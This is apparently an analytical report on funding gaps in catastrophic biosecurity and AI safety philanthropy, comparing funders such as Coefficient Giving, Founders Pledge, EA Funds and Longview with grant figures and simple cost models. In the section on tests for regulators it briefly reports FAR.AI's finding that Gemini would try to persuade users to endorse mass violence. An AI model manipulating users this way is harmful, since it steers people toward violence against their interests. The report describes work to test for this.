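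SoGive asked who would do the AI work if SecureBio did not exist. SecureBio said RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, did similar work, but thought neither had the same focus on threats that spread exponentially. It also expected AI companies to prefer their own staff, whom it considered a poor substitute for independent testers.

Two years later, Coefficient described rigorous AI evaluations as one of its two main interests where AI and biology overlap. The best-documented gap from 2024 is therefore in an area that the field's largest funder is now trying to fill. A donor would need updated figures from SecureBio to know whether any of that gap remains.

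### Germicidal light

Germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates microbes, and one form, far-UVC, might continuously disinfect the air in occupied rooms. Ruhl thought germicidal ultraviolet light was probably a better investment than a new vaccine against a known virus, because it had attracted less money and should work against many pathogens, even if no one knows in advance which one will cause the next pandemic.

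The 2024 analyst found the same pattern, attributing most work on far-UVC to organisations with links to effective altruism. The publicly recorded sums are modest. Founders Pledge gave $150,000 to Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that develops far-UVC and other ways of blocking transmission. Coefficient gave Blueprint $900,000 for general support, according to Coefficient Giving's *Tyler Whitmer scoping work for biosecurity legal research*, and spent another $165,000 on a far-UVC event that Longview ran in 2023, according to Coefficient's list of grants. This research needs laboratories and years of safety and efficacy testing, so a lack of money was plausibly limiting it.

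Both funders have since put more weight on other ways to block transmission. In November 2024 Founders Pledge described two grants for policy advocacy on better protective equipment. Coefficient's 2026 call places germicidal ultraviolet light outside its core priorities, among work it is "much less likely to fund". Coefficient favours projects such as stockpiles of reusable respirators, air filters improvised from household textiles, and disinfectants that people could easily make or store.

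Coefficient does not explain its decision about ultraviolet light, but it says it wants cheap tools that people can deploy widely and at short notice. Fitting lamps in a large share of the world's buildings would be neither cheap nor quick. Coefficient would still consider an outstanding proposal, and one of its example projects is a simple way for people to measure how well ultraviolet light, vapours or filters clean the air in a room.

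Coefficient's reluctance to fund far-UVC may leave more room for outside money in 2026 than in 2023, but it should also make donors cautious. Coefficient knows the technology well and has paid for work on it, so it may be reluctant because it doubts far-UVC's cost-effectiveness. A donor who steps in should have some reason to think that Coefficient has underestimated far-UVC, or that it is worth having as a slower, long-term defence alongside respirators.

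### How much donors give now

Founders Pledge currently estimates philanthropic funding for catastrophic biosecurity at "tens to low hundreds of millions" of dollars a year. The 2026 total must be nearer the top of that range, since Coefficient's grants alone had passed $150 million by September. Coefficient had expected over $100 million when it published its call for proposals in the spring.

Coefficient's biosecurity spending has grown sharply. One reader of the 2024 analysis counted $191 million in Coefficient's public biosecurity grants over the roughly nine years to February 2024. Coefficient spent almost four-fifths of that sum in less than nine months of 2026.

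All of these figures describe spending. Founders Pledge calls the field "severely underfunded", but neither it nor Coefficient estimates how much more money the field could use well.

The recent growth gives a rough estimate of the gap in 2024, when Coefficient gave $30 million. If the grants of 2026 are about as good as those of 2024, and if people could have done the same work two years earlier, the gap was more than $120 million a year. Both conditions are doubtful, because some grantees did not exist in 2024 and advances in AI have since made some of the work more urgent.

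Coefficient was not short of money in 2024, so its budget probably did not limit its spending. More likely limits were the number of good proposals, the number of staff who could assess or create them, and how urgent Coefficient thought the problem was. Its application process in 2026 is consistent with a shortage of staff time. Since the call closed, Coefficient has accepted proposals by email, but it applies a high bar and does not promise to answer them all.

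80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* is also more cautious than Founders Pledge about what money can achieve. In the Founders Pledge guide, Ruhl argues that donors understand the problem well and have many actionable projects to choose from. 80,000 Hours rates progress as "moderately tractable" and expects many small reductions in risk, with no easy solution. This view still supports giving, but with a slower rise in spending than the guide's confident tone might suggest.

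### Dependence on Coefficient Giving

Founders Pledge sees a second kind of gap, which is that too much of the field's money may come from one source, even if the total is enough. It says it works with Coefficient to bring in new donors so that critical projects do not depend on a single funder.

The 2024 analyst thought, without great confidence, that funders linked to effective altruism supplied over 80% of philanthropy aimed specifically at catastrophic biological risks. Coefficient provided about 70% of the money from the four such funders mentioned earlier. The field's best-known policy institutes, including the Johns Hopkins centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, had all received grants from Coefficient. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025), a Nuclear Threat Initiative report on AI and biology, states in its acknowledgements that the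 work would not have been possible without Coefficient's support.

If other donors gave a hypothetical $50 million in a year when Coefficient gave $150 million, Coefficient's departure would remove three-quarters of the field's philanthropic income. MacArthur's exit from nuclear security removed about a third of that field's. The comparison would be alarming even if other donors gave twice as much.

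It is less clear how a donor should respond to this. Suppose a newcomer gives $10 million a year to groups that Coefficient already supports. If Coefficient stays, total funding rises by 5%, or by less if Coefficient cuts its grants to those groups in response. If Coefficient leaves, the same $10 million adds 20% to the remaining funding. The gift is therefore mainly useful as insurance against Coefficient leaving, and only if the donor is still willing to give when that happens. A promise of several years' support, or a reserve held in case Coefficient leaves, might provide this insurance better than paying part of a budget that Coefficient would otherwise cover in full.

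Dependence also limits which ideas get money. Comparing Ruhl's recommendations from 2023 with Coefficient's priorities from 2026 gives an idea of where another donor could add something:

| Work that Founders Pledge recommended | Coefficient's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training people and advocating better policy | Core priority |
| DNA screening and safeguards for AI | Core priority |
| Protective equipment | Core priority |
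| Germicidal light | Outside core priorities |
| Early warning that can detect unknown pathogens | Mostly outside, though advocacy for government funding is a priority |
| Vaccines and treatments that developers can adapt quickly | Outside core priorities |

Coefficient is probably least likely to replace another donor's money in the bottom half of the table, where ordinary health funders also spend most. The 2024 analyst's largest categories were rapid vaccines, at roughly $309 million a year, and disease surveillance, at roughly $205 million. An early-warning project may have no chance of funding from Coefficient but a good chance with the Gates Foundation. Germicidal light has no alternative funder on a comparable scale, judging by how little money the analyst found for it elsewhere.

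Other advisors' own funds are too small to balance Coefficient's giving. In 2025 the whole Founders Pledge fund gave less than 3% of what Coefficient gave to biosecurity alone. Founders Pledge has more influence through its members, who gave $30.3 million to charities working on global risks in 2023. Only $9.2 million of that went to its recommendations, so Founders Pledge may be able to redirect some of the rest, though it does not say how much of it was for biosecurity.

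Longview Philanthropy has taken on little of this role in public. It says its now-closed Emerging Challenges Fund granted just over $3.5 million in four years across three subjects, one of which was engineered pathogens. The fund's listed managers included specialists in AI and nuclear policy but none in biosecurity, and Longview's remaining funds cover only those two subjects. Longview may still recommend biosecurity projects to rich clients in private, but for other donors the closure removed one of the few alternatives to Coefficient's judgement.

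### Are there fewer opportunities left?

EA Funds says its Transformative AI Fund leaves out biosecurity work that doesn't overlap with AI because it currently sees fewer opportunities there and has limited expertise in the area. These two reasons are hard to separate, since limited expertise also makes good projects harder to recognise.

The fund's staffing suggests that expertise explains much of it. Lowe Lundin, who leads the fund, previously ran AI grantmaking at another foundation, and the fund was looking for a colleague who knew the AI field well. People with biosecurity projects have little reason to approach such a team. The fund's predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, had also been moving away from biosecurity. Caleb Parikh, who led the old fund, wrote in reply to *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI* (FJehn, 2025) that recent biosecurity grants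 had been "relatively rare".

However, Coefficient more than doubled its biosecurity grants in 2026, which it is unlikely to have done if its specialists had been running out of worthwhile projects. Its call for proposals describes more than two dozen hypothetical projects, but these are needs rather than funding gaps, and some have nobody to carry them out. The suggestions include a programme to match co-founders and a fellowship to bring computational biologists into the field, which would make little sense if capable teams were already waiting for funding.

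The post *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* supports this reading. It mentions a handful of training programmes on AI and biology but only one dedicated exclusively to biosecurity. If few people enter the field, a fund that waits for applications may see few good ones outside the overlap with AI, even if much useful work remains.

The Transformative AI Fund could be right that there is less for it to do in biosecurity, even if larger donors have plenty to fund. Its typical grant can support a researcher or a small policy project but would cover little of the cost of building a respirator stockpile or testing a new way to clean air. Coefficient also runs a separate programme for people who want to move into biosecurity, which already helps some of the people a small fund might otherwise support.

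The fund's decision is therefore mainly evidence about the fund. The decision is only "for now", and "fewer" means fewer than in AI safety, where the fund's team has the most contacts. Data on applications would be more informative. Parikh offered in 2025 to check whether the old fund's mix of applications differed from its mix of grants. If specialists had rejected most of the biosecurity applications, that would suggest a shortage of good small projects. If hardly anyone had applied, the fund's experience would be very weak evidence of how many projects a biosecurity team could find.

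## Which AI safety work do the funds say lacks money?

AI safety receives far more philanthropic money than nuclear security or biosecurity, but its funders say some work still goes unfunded. The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor have argued for small grants to individuals and new projects. Longview Philanthropy has argued for funding policy work, and Founders Pledge wants regulators to have better tests of AI models. Coefficient Giving says many organisations need donors other than itself.

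### Small grants to individuals and new projects

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave fictional examples of marginal grants at five budget levels for the next six months. Each level added grants to those at the levels below it.

| Budget for six months | Example of what the fund would add |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $55,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to look for new ways in which advanced models fail |
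| $1 million | $120,000 for a researcher to develop a new approach to interpretability, the study of how models work internally |
| $5 million | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher |
| $7.5 million | $58,000 for a communications firm to train staff at organisations concerned with the long-term future |
| $10 million | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the fund's managers did not think particularly impactful |

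The examples get weaker quite quickly. Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, said a common borderline applicant was a student or recent graduate of a leading university whose mentor liked the research plan more than the fund did. Such applications would usually have scored a little below the threshold of 2.5 and just above the older one of 2.0. The case for extra money was therefore strongest somewhere between $1 million and $5 million. The ranking is rough because managers scored applications mainly to decide whether they passed, and took less care over clearly good or clearly bad ones.

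In a separate appeal that month, the Long-Term Future Fund said it would ideally spend $1 million a month on grants. Over six months, with $200,000 of running costs, that came to $6.2 million. The fund expected about $700,000 from donors, which Coefficient's two-for-one match would raise to $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million. The fund did not subtract its $1 million in reserves and firm pledges, and its target was higher than the $5 million that went with a threshold of 2.5. With the $5 million target, subtracting the reserves, pledges and matched donations would leave a gap of $1.9 million, or somewhat more if the expected donations already included the pledges.

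The managers also disagreed about how much more money the fund could use. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants of his grantmaking career, but was unsure how valuable funding beyond about $2 million would be. Many graduates of the MATS training programme had just applied for money to continue their research and needed an answer soon. Lawrence Chan thought the fund could use an extra $2 million to $3 million, and wanted to approve between a third and a half of the AI safety applications in one batch.

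Later figures allow a rough check on Chan's estimate. The fund approved 159 of the 672 applications that passed its initial screening, or 24% (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *May 2023 to March 2024*, 2024). Approving a third to a half would have meant 65 to 177 more grants. At the average approved size of about $39,600, these would have cost another $2.6 million to $7 million and brought the 11-month total to between $8.9 million and $13.3 million. The fund's target of $1 million a month, or $11 million over the same period, is near the middle of that range. Chan's batch may have been unusually good, though, so the agreement could be partly luck.

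By mid-September, donors had given about $1.1 million in response to the appeal, or $3.3 million with the match. Zhang wrote that the fund was "no longer very funding constrained", although it could still use more. EA Funds (2023) announced in December that Coefficient's $3.5 million in matching money had run out, which meant donors had given at least $1.75 million.

### Why the fund's giving fell

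The fund's spending kept falling anyway. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures for the period before the appeal, and Manifund took the 2025 figures from EA Funds' public database.

| Period | Average paid out per month | Share of all applications approved |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $760,000 | 37% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $490,000 | 19% |
| 2025 | $100,000 | Unknown |

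A shortage of money explains the first drop well. The approval rate halved while applications arrived at a similar rate, with 878 in the year to March 2023 and 825 in the next period, which lasted 11 months.

The second drop is much larger. Manifund puts the fund's giving at $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 and at $1.2 million across 20 grants in 2025. EA Funds sometimes adds old grants to the database late, so the 2025 total may rise. But late entries could explain the whole drop only if the database were missing more than three-quarters of that year's giving.

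Donations were probably lower in 2025 because EA Funds did little public fundraising, but a lack of donations does not seem to have been the main limit. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* reports that the fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed in August 2026. That is three times what it gave away in all of 2025.

The fund planned to spend about $2.8 million of its balance on existing applications and similar projects, and did not expect to lower its funding bar significantly to do so. There is therefore little sign that it had run out of good projects.

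There is better evidence that the Long-Term Future Fund lacked staff time. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) describes the fund as in "maintenance mode" until it could hire a full-time head. EA Funds director Loïc Watine wrote in spring 2026 that some applicants had waited too long for decisions and that part-time managers could not also be expected to find projects and build trust with donors. By then, the Animal Welfare Fund, also part of EA Funds, had gone from raising about $3 million a year to $10 million after it got full-time leadership. Animal welfare has different donors, but the comparison suggests that having too few staff was partly why the Long-Term Future Fund received low donations.

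Administrative problems made things worse. *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June* (Nicole S and calebp, 2025) announced that EA Funds would make no payments for two months that summer because of a legal reorganisation. At the fund's earlier rate, two months of grants would have come to less than $1 million, and many could still have gone out later in the year. Parikh, the fund's outgoing lead, also found that grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects created legal work and risk for the charity that housed the fund, so Parikh had begun to avoid some of them.

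The fall to $1.2 million is therefore a poor measure of how much money small projects needed. In 2023 the fund didn't have enough money for all the good applications it received, but by 2025 it had money that its managers were not granting.

### Do small projects still lack money?

EA Funds says that small AI safety projects and new organisations lack money. It argues that many institutions do not make grants as small as $25,000, and that more people would start organisations if they did not have to give up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. EA Funds estimates that its new Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million, could spend several times more. It expects most of the grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal.

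*We're building grantmaking.ai*, a 2026 announcement of a new funding platform, makes a similar case for projects too small for the large funders. The platform's first round offers some evidence. According to Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and 33 projects shared $1 million. If all 33 were among the 91 endorsed, 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding them at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost $1.8 million.

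Some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere, because small grants are much easier to get than they were in 2023. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has made 1,276 grants worth just over $9 million, nearly all of them in 2026. These average about $7,200, but a newer BlueDot programme offers new projects $20,000 to $200,000, almost exactly the range the Transformative AI Fund wants to cover. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also raised the combined budget for its fast "speculation grants" from $4 million to about $20 million. Donations to the Transformative AI Fund in late 2026 therefore probably support less neglected work than donations to its predecessor did in August 2023.

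### Policy work that large funders find hard to support

Longview Philanthropy's best example of a gap in policy work comes from the European Union. In 2024 its Emerging Challenges Fund gave $733,000 to six civil society organisations, more than half of the money it granted that year. The EU had already passed its AI Act and invited the six to help draft the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the Act. Longview thought the work was important and easy to explain to donors. It also thought the organisations needed money quickly, and from several sources, to be credibly independent of any interest group.

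This funding gap is more convincing than most. Someone other than the funder had already decided that the organisations could contribute, and the drafting had a timetable, so a grant a year later would have been nearly useless. Some of the six would presumably have taken part without the money, but with fewer staff. The average of about $122,000 each might pay for roughly one or two extra people.

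European groups now have another possible funder, the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors. It funds AI governance work in Europe and Asia, including the Institute for Law & AI's EU team. Manifund reports that Astralis had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, over 80 times what Longview gave the six organisations. But Astralis takes no unsolicited applications, so a group it has not noticed may still lack money.

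In November 2025 Longview Philanthropy also described policy advocacy in the United States as an underfunded priority, but gave no estimate of the shortfall. Its private Frontier AI Fund supports advocacy, along with research, engineering and the training of new people. In its first nine months the fund paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each, which is a very different scale from the grants in Europe.

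The Frontier AI Fund had raised $20 million by then, so $8.9 million remained, enough for about seven more months at the same pace. A fund that wants to respond to urgent opportunities has to keep some cash, and some of the donations may have arrived late. Still, the fund could make its next grant in September 2025 without finding another donor. A donor considering giving $1 million would want to know what Longview expected to support after spending the balance.

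Longview says that reporting only to large donors lets it support riskier or confidential projects. That is a good reason for privacy in politics, where publicity can harm a campaign. But limited reporting also means that other donors cannot see how much of the $11.1 million went to advocacy, and have to take Longview's word that advocacy is underfunded.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) offers better evidence because it tells donors what the largest funder won't support, which they usually have to guess. Coefficient sometimes finds projects that it considers outstanding but that Good Ventures, its main source of money, chooses not to fund, such as conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. The appeal gives no total for these projects, so donors learn that *F*, the money such groups can expect, is low, but not how many such groups there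 are.

Some policy work goes unfunded because funders disagree about whether it helps. According to Manifund, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds did not make some of the grants its evaluators recommended in 2026. The company has said it does not want to support work likely to inflame public debate about AI, and it asked outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposals with disputed effects. A donor considering a campaign that others have turned down should find out whether those funders lacked money or thought the campaign would do harm.

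### Tests that regulators can use

The EU AI Office was due to gain powers on 2 August 2026 to enforce rules on the most advanced models, and American and British government institutes test models with developers' cooperation. Founders Pledge argues that these bodies are all small and depend on outside experts for their basic work. In the first half of 2026, three of its five AI grants paid for better tests. Those three were worth $763,000, out of a total of about $1.16 million.

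The largest grant was $500,000 to FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini model would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even when it refused a direct request to do so. Google then built its own tests for manipulation, and the share of such requests that Gemini complied with fell by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge paid for FAR.AI to develop similar tests for the EU AI Office before August. It also gave Apart Research $200,000 for a team to work for six months on measures of manipulation for the same office.

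The remaining $63,000 went to the EvalEval Coalition, whose members study how to evaluate AI. Two groups can get different scores when they run the same test on the same model, because they set the test up differently and don't record how. The coalition has designed a standard format for results, which the American government's testing institute has adopted. The grant pays for a public site where people can compare results.

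Founders Pledge chose a neglected risk, manipulation by AI. It says Google is the only major developer whose published safety framework treats manipulation as a capability to track. The deadline also made it less likely that a slower funder would pay in time.

FAR.AI was not short of money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that it had secured commitments of more than $30 million during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the science foundation Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. The grant from Founders Pledge adds less than 2% to that. FAR.AI planned to double its research staff to more than 30 and start a team to work with governments on ways to check developers' safety claims, which is close to what Founders Pledge wanted to fund.

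The manipulation tests could have lacked money if the existing funders had restricted their grants to other projects or spread them over several years. But if FAR.AI would otherwise have paid for the tests from its flexible funds, the $500,000 was in effect a general donation to FAR.AI and did not add to the EU's testing capacity.

The EvalEval grant seems less likely to have replaced money from other sources. A coalition of 400 people at many institutions has no obvious budget of its own for a public site, and everyone who uses test results benefits from a common format whether or not they paid for it.

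When philanthropists pay for a regulator's work, governments may find it easier to leave that work out of their budgets. The risk is small for a six-month project before a deadline, but larger if the same organisations need new grants every year.

### Institutions that could close or duplicate each other's work

Founders Pledge made its other two grants because it thinks useful institutions may not last. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for opinion polling and press work to defend the UK's AI Security Institute. Founders Pledge believes political support for the institute has weakened and that rebuilding it would cost far more than protecting it.

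The comparison of costs is plausible, but the chance that $100,000 prevents the closure matters more. Suppose, for illustration, that rebuilding the institute would cost £100 million, or roughly $130 million. The grant would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of closure by about 0.08 percentage points. It may not achieve even that, because nobody knows how much a poll or a newspaper article affects a government's decision.

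The final grant, $301,600 for the Berlin non-profit Future Matters, pays for groups that coordinate about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. Founders Pledge says that when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of organisations each had to work out what had happened and what to say, so they duplicated effort and contradicted each other in public.

The grant comes to about $2,300 for each organisation in the network, which most of them could probably afford. But each one benefits from the coordination even if it leaves the others to pay, so an outside funder may be the simplest solution. Two other organisations had already handed their coordination groups to Future Matters because they could not keep them going. This supports the claim that the work lacked a steady source of money, though it could also mean that the two organisations did not value the groups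 enough to keep paying for them.

### The case for more than one funder

Coefficient's 2025 appeal also covers organisations that it already supports. Many of its top grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. Policy groups have another reason to seek other donors, because their funders affect how others see them. For example, a group working on European policy benefits from having European donors, and a right-of-centre group benefits from having right-of-centre donors.

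Coefficient claims that it can typically direct outside donors to opportunities that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It does not show how it calculated this, but one of its reasons could explain such a ratio. If an organisation will take no more than half its money from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else allows it to accept another dollar from Good Ventures.

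Let *k* be the value of a dollar to that organisation, compared with a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal grant. An outside dollar brings the organisation $2, which does 2*k* of good. The matching dollar would otherwise have gone to the marginal grant, where it would have done 1 of good. The net value of the outside dollar is therefore:

2*k* − 1

If the organisation is no better than the marginal grant, *k* is 1 and the matching adds nothing. With *k* at 1.5 the outside dollar is worth 2, and with *k* at 3 it is worth 5. Coefficient's range would follow if the organisations short of other donors were 1.5 to 3 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grants. The calculation applies only while the limit restricts Good Ventures' giving, because once an organisation has plenty of other donors, another outside dollar no longer allows Good Ventures to give more.

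The claim also describes opportunities that Coefficient picks for the donors it advises, who give at least $250,000 a year. Someone who gives to AI safety without that help can't assume the same ratio.

Coefficient also points out that philanthropists spent roughly 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024, but totals like these show little about what the next dollar would achieve. Coefficient is more persuasive when it admits that it was slow to recognise that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. It is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which the former investment manager JueYan Zhang founded in 2023, was already paying for some of that research.

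That example concerns independent judgement, which new money does not automatically bring. A donor who follows Coefficient's recommendations adds a name to a grantee's list of supporters, but Coefficient still chooses the grantee. Longview's pooled Emerging Challenges Fund had 2,171 donors in 2025, which made it hard to say that any one interest was paying, but a few grantmakers at Longview still chose the grants. A large, mixed pool also could not give a conservative group recognisably conservative backing. Coefficient says this is why it usually helps donors to give separately.

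The Long-Term Future Fund tried to become more independent in 2023. Asya Bergal, who worked for Coefficient, stepped down as its chair, and Coefficient replaced its fixed grants with the two-for-one match. Under the old arrangement, an extra dollar from the public could have led Coefficient to give a dollar less. The fund also wanted small projects to be free to disagree with Coefficient without fearing for their income. Some newer sources of small grants do not offer that freedom. BlueDot, for example, received a $25.6 million general grant from Coefficient in 2025.

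An organisation that needs to be independent of AI companies also has good reason to want other donors, even when its budget is full. FAR.AI's principal supporters include the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google. FAR.AI also publishes embarrassing findings about Google's models. Nothing suggests that the money has influenced its work.

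Some funders have adopted rules about financial ties to AI companies. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that it would by default donate its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it would not profit from the policies it supports. Doubts about such ties can also deter donors. One reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 appeal would have given $300,000 to $400,000 but worried that AI safety work was helping to advance AI, and mentioned that several people named in the appeal had ties to Anthropic.

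Parikh expects AI company employees to give billions of dollars in the coming years. Their donations could close many of the gaps that the funds describe, but would reduce the share of funding that has no connection to the industry. Groups that test the companies' models or lobby for laws to restrain them need this independent funding, and may find it harder to raise even as the field's total funding grows.

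## Is AI safety short of money, or of organisations that can spend it?

AI safety funders expect to give roughly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and several say money is no longer the main limit on the field. EA Funds thinks there are too few organisations. Coefficient Giving says it lacks founders to back and staff to find them. Yet in the same year, small projects that reviewers had endorsed did not get grants.

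### The increase in 2026

The expected totals in Manifund's bulletin add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with about $570 million for 2025. These are the six largest funders:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
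| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a deleted hiring page |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100 million | Plan in a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Recommended grants |

Only the last figure is for grants that a funder has already decided on. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and cybersecurity. It had not published a list of these grants by November.

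Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for 2025, less than Manifund's figure, and says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its figures cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund added up two public lists of grants, one of which, judging by its name, may include work on other catastrophic risks.

Those lists showed $287 million for 2026 by November. They left out at least three grants that Coefficient had announced, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Adding the three brings the total to about $527 million, so roughly half of the expected $1 billion is publicly documented.

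A commitment can also cover several years. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group. If the average commitment lasted two years, $1 billion of commitments would pay for about $500 million of work a year.

Longview's $60 million figure comes from a staff member's post. Longview later said it had directed over $75 million in 2025, but that figure covers all its causes. It no longer publishes a target for 2026 and says only that it expects the total to be "substantially bigger".

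The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in connection with its 2026 main round, which matches Manifund's figure. Jaan Tallinn provided all $34.3 million of the 2025 round and $34.1 million in 2026. Nearly all of the increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Coefficient's grants.

Manifund warns that its table counts some money twice, for example when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact and BlueDot passes money on in small grants. But the increase doesn't depend on the weakest figures, because the total would still double if every funder except Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave only what it gave in 2025.

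### The argument for funding new organisations

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the theory that the field will soon have more money than it can use well. Its argument has four premises:

1. Wealth from AI companies may add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to the amount that donors intend to give.
2. Organisations absorb money, because they can hire people and run projects.
3. The field has too few organisations, and new ones take time to build.
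4. Small, early grants persuade more people to start them.

EA Funds concludes that donors should make such grants now, before most of the money arrives.

The first premise comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), which adds up three pools of wealth. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth, or about $90 billion, and Anthropic employees' charitable accounts might hold $60 billion. If donors gave 10% of this $370 billion each year, that would be $37 billion a year. The upper figure of about $100 billion assumes that both companies double in value and donors give 15%.

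Critics mostly dispute the 10% figure. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who says the ultra-wealthy normally give about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, the same $370 billion would yield $4.4 billion a year. In *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?* (2026), Vota applied the 5% minimum that American law sets for private foundations and got about $17 billion.

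A single payout rate doesn't suit these pools well. Ransohoff notes that foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average, and donor-advised funds (accounts holding money that donors have already set aside for charity) 20% to 25%. Applying 5% to the OpenAI Foundation, 1.2% to the co-founders and 20% to the employees' accounts gives about $24 billion a year. Even that may be too high for the next year or two. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation planned to invest just over $1 billion across all its programmes in a year, about 0.5% of its stake.

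The estimate also covers every cause, not just AI safety. Doubling the $1.85 billion that AI safety funders expect to give in 2026 would take 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion, but 42% of the $4.4 billion. AI safety could therefore receive much more money under the high estimate even if most donors preferred other causes, but under the low estimate it would have to be their favourite cause.

EA Funds' argument does not depend on the full $37 billion, because giving to AI safety is already growing quickly. Coefficient is also preparing for an influx of new donors, though it says the size and timing are unclear.

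### Do new organisations have to absorb the money?

The second premise is mostly right, but existing organisations can also expand and spend more. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to raise salaries and buy more computing power for research.

Higher spending is a poor measure of absorptive capacity because the money has to produce useful work. A salary rise adds much more useful work if it brings a good engineer into the field than if it only moves a researcher from one safety group to another. Money for computing power is useful if researchers already have experiments they can't afford to run.

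Geneva Global would prefer donors to expand proven programmes and merge similar groups, because it thinks charities already run too many pilots. Its advice is for the whole social sector, which has many more established programmes than AI safety does. The advice is still relevant to the third premise, which EA Funds doesn't support with a count of existing organisations or an estimate of how many the field needs.

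A recruitment post by Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser gives some support for that premise. He wrote that the field needed dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

### How much a small grant can do

The fourth premise is plausible for people who must choose between a secure job and months of fundraising. But most new projects stay small or fail, so the case for funding them early depends on how much money the few that succeed can later spend.

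Suppose, for illustration, that a fund spends $4 million on 40 grants of $100,000. One leads to an organisation that would not otherwise have existed and that later absorbs $20 million. The other 39 achieve nothing. Let *d* be the extra good that each later dollar does at the new organisation, as a fraction of what it would have done in its donor's next-best option. The gain is then:

$20 million × *d*

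If the $4 million could also have gone to something as good as what the later donors would otherwise have funded, the grants are worth making only if the new organisation is more than 20% better than that alternative (*d* above 0.2).

This is why EA Funds' argument depends on the coming wealth. While money is scarce, *d* is small because donors have other excellent projects to fund. Once money is plentiful and they have funded those projects, a good new organisation is a much larger improvement on what is left.

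The value of *d* also depends on what else donors are willing to fund. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) collects proposals for using the new wealth, and includes an argument that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively. A donor who is equally happy to buy vaccines for poor countries has a good alternative to a mediocre AI project, and so has less reason to pay for new organisations than a donor who only wants to fund AI safety.

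Timing is the more serious problem. EA Funds cites Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will matter disproportionately for whether enough organisations exist in time. Even a successful project can take longer than that to grow. BlueDot began in 2022 and, according to Manifund, still had six staff in spring 2026, though it had 20 by late October. The typical project probably grows more slowly or not at all.

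Small grants made in late 2026 are therefore unlikely to produce many organisations that can spend tens of millions of dollars by 2028. They make more sense if the new money keeps coming for a decade. Resolution received $160 million at the start, instead of growing from small grants, because Coefficient already had confidence in its leader, Geoffrey Irving.

EA Funds also cites Coefficient's decision to add $825 million to its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations, partly to create opportunities that future donors can expand. This is a good precedent for spending sooner but a weaker one for spending in small amounts, because GiveWell mostly recommends programmes that can already use large sums.

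The Transformative AI Fund hopes to spend several times its $1 million seed grant. That might mean $3 million to $5 million, at most 0.5% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Even in a field with too few large organisations, the fund could easily find enough good small projects to use that amount. Donors can't yet check this, because none of its grants had appeared in EA Funds' public database by November. The fund has promised a first report before the end of the year.

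### Endorsed projects that got nothing

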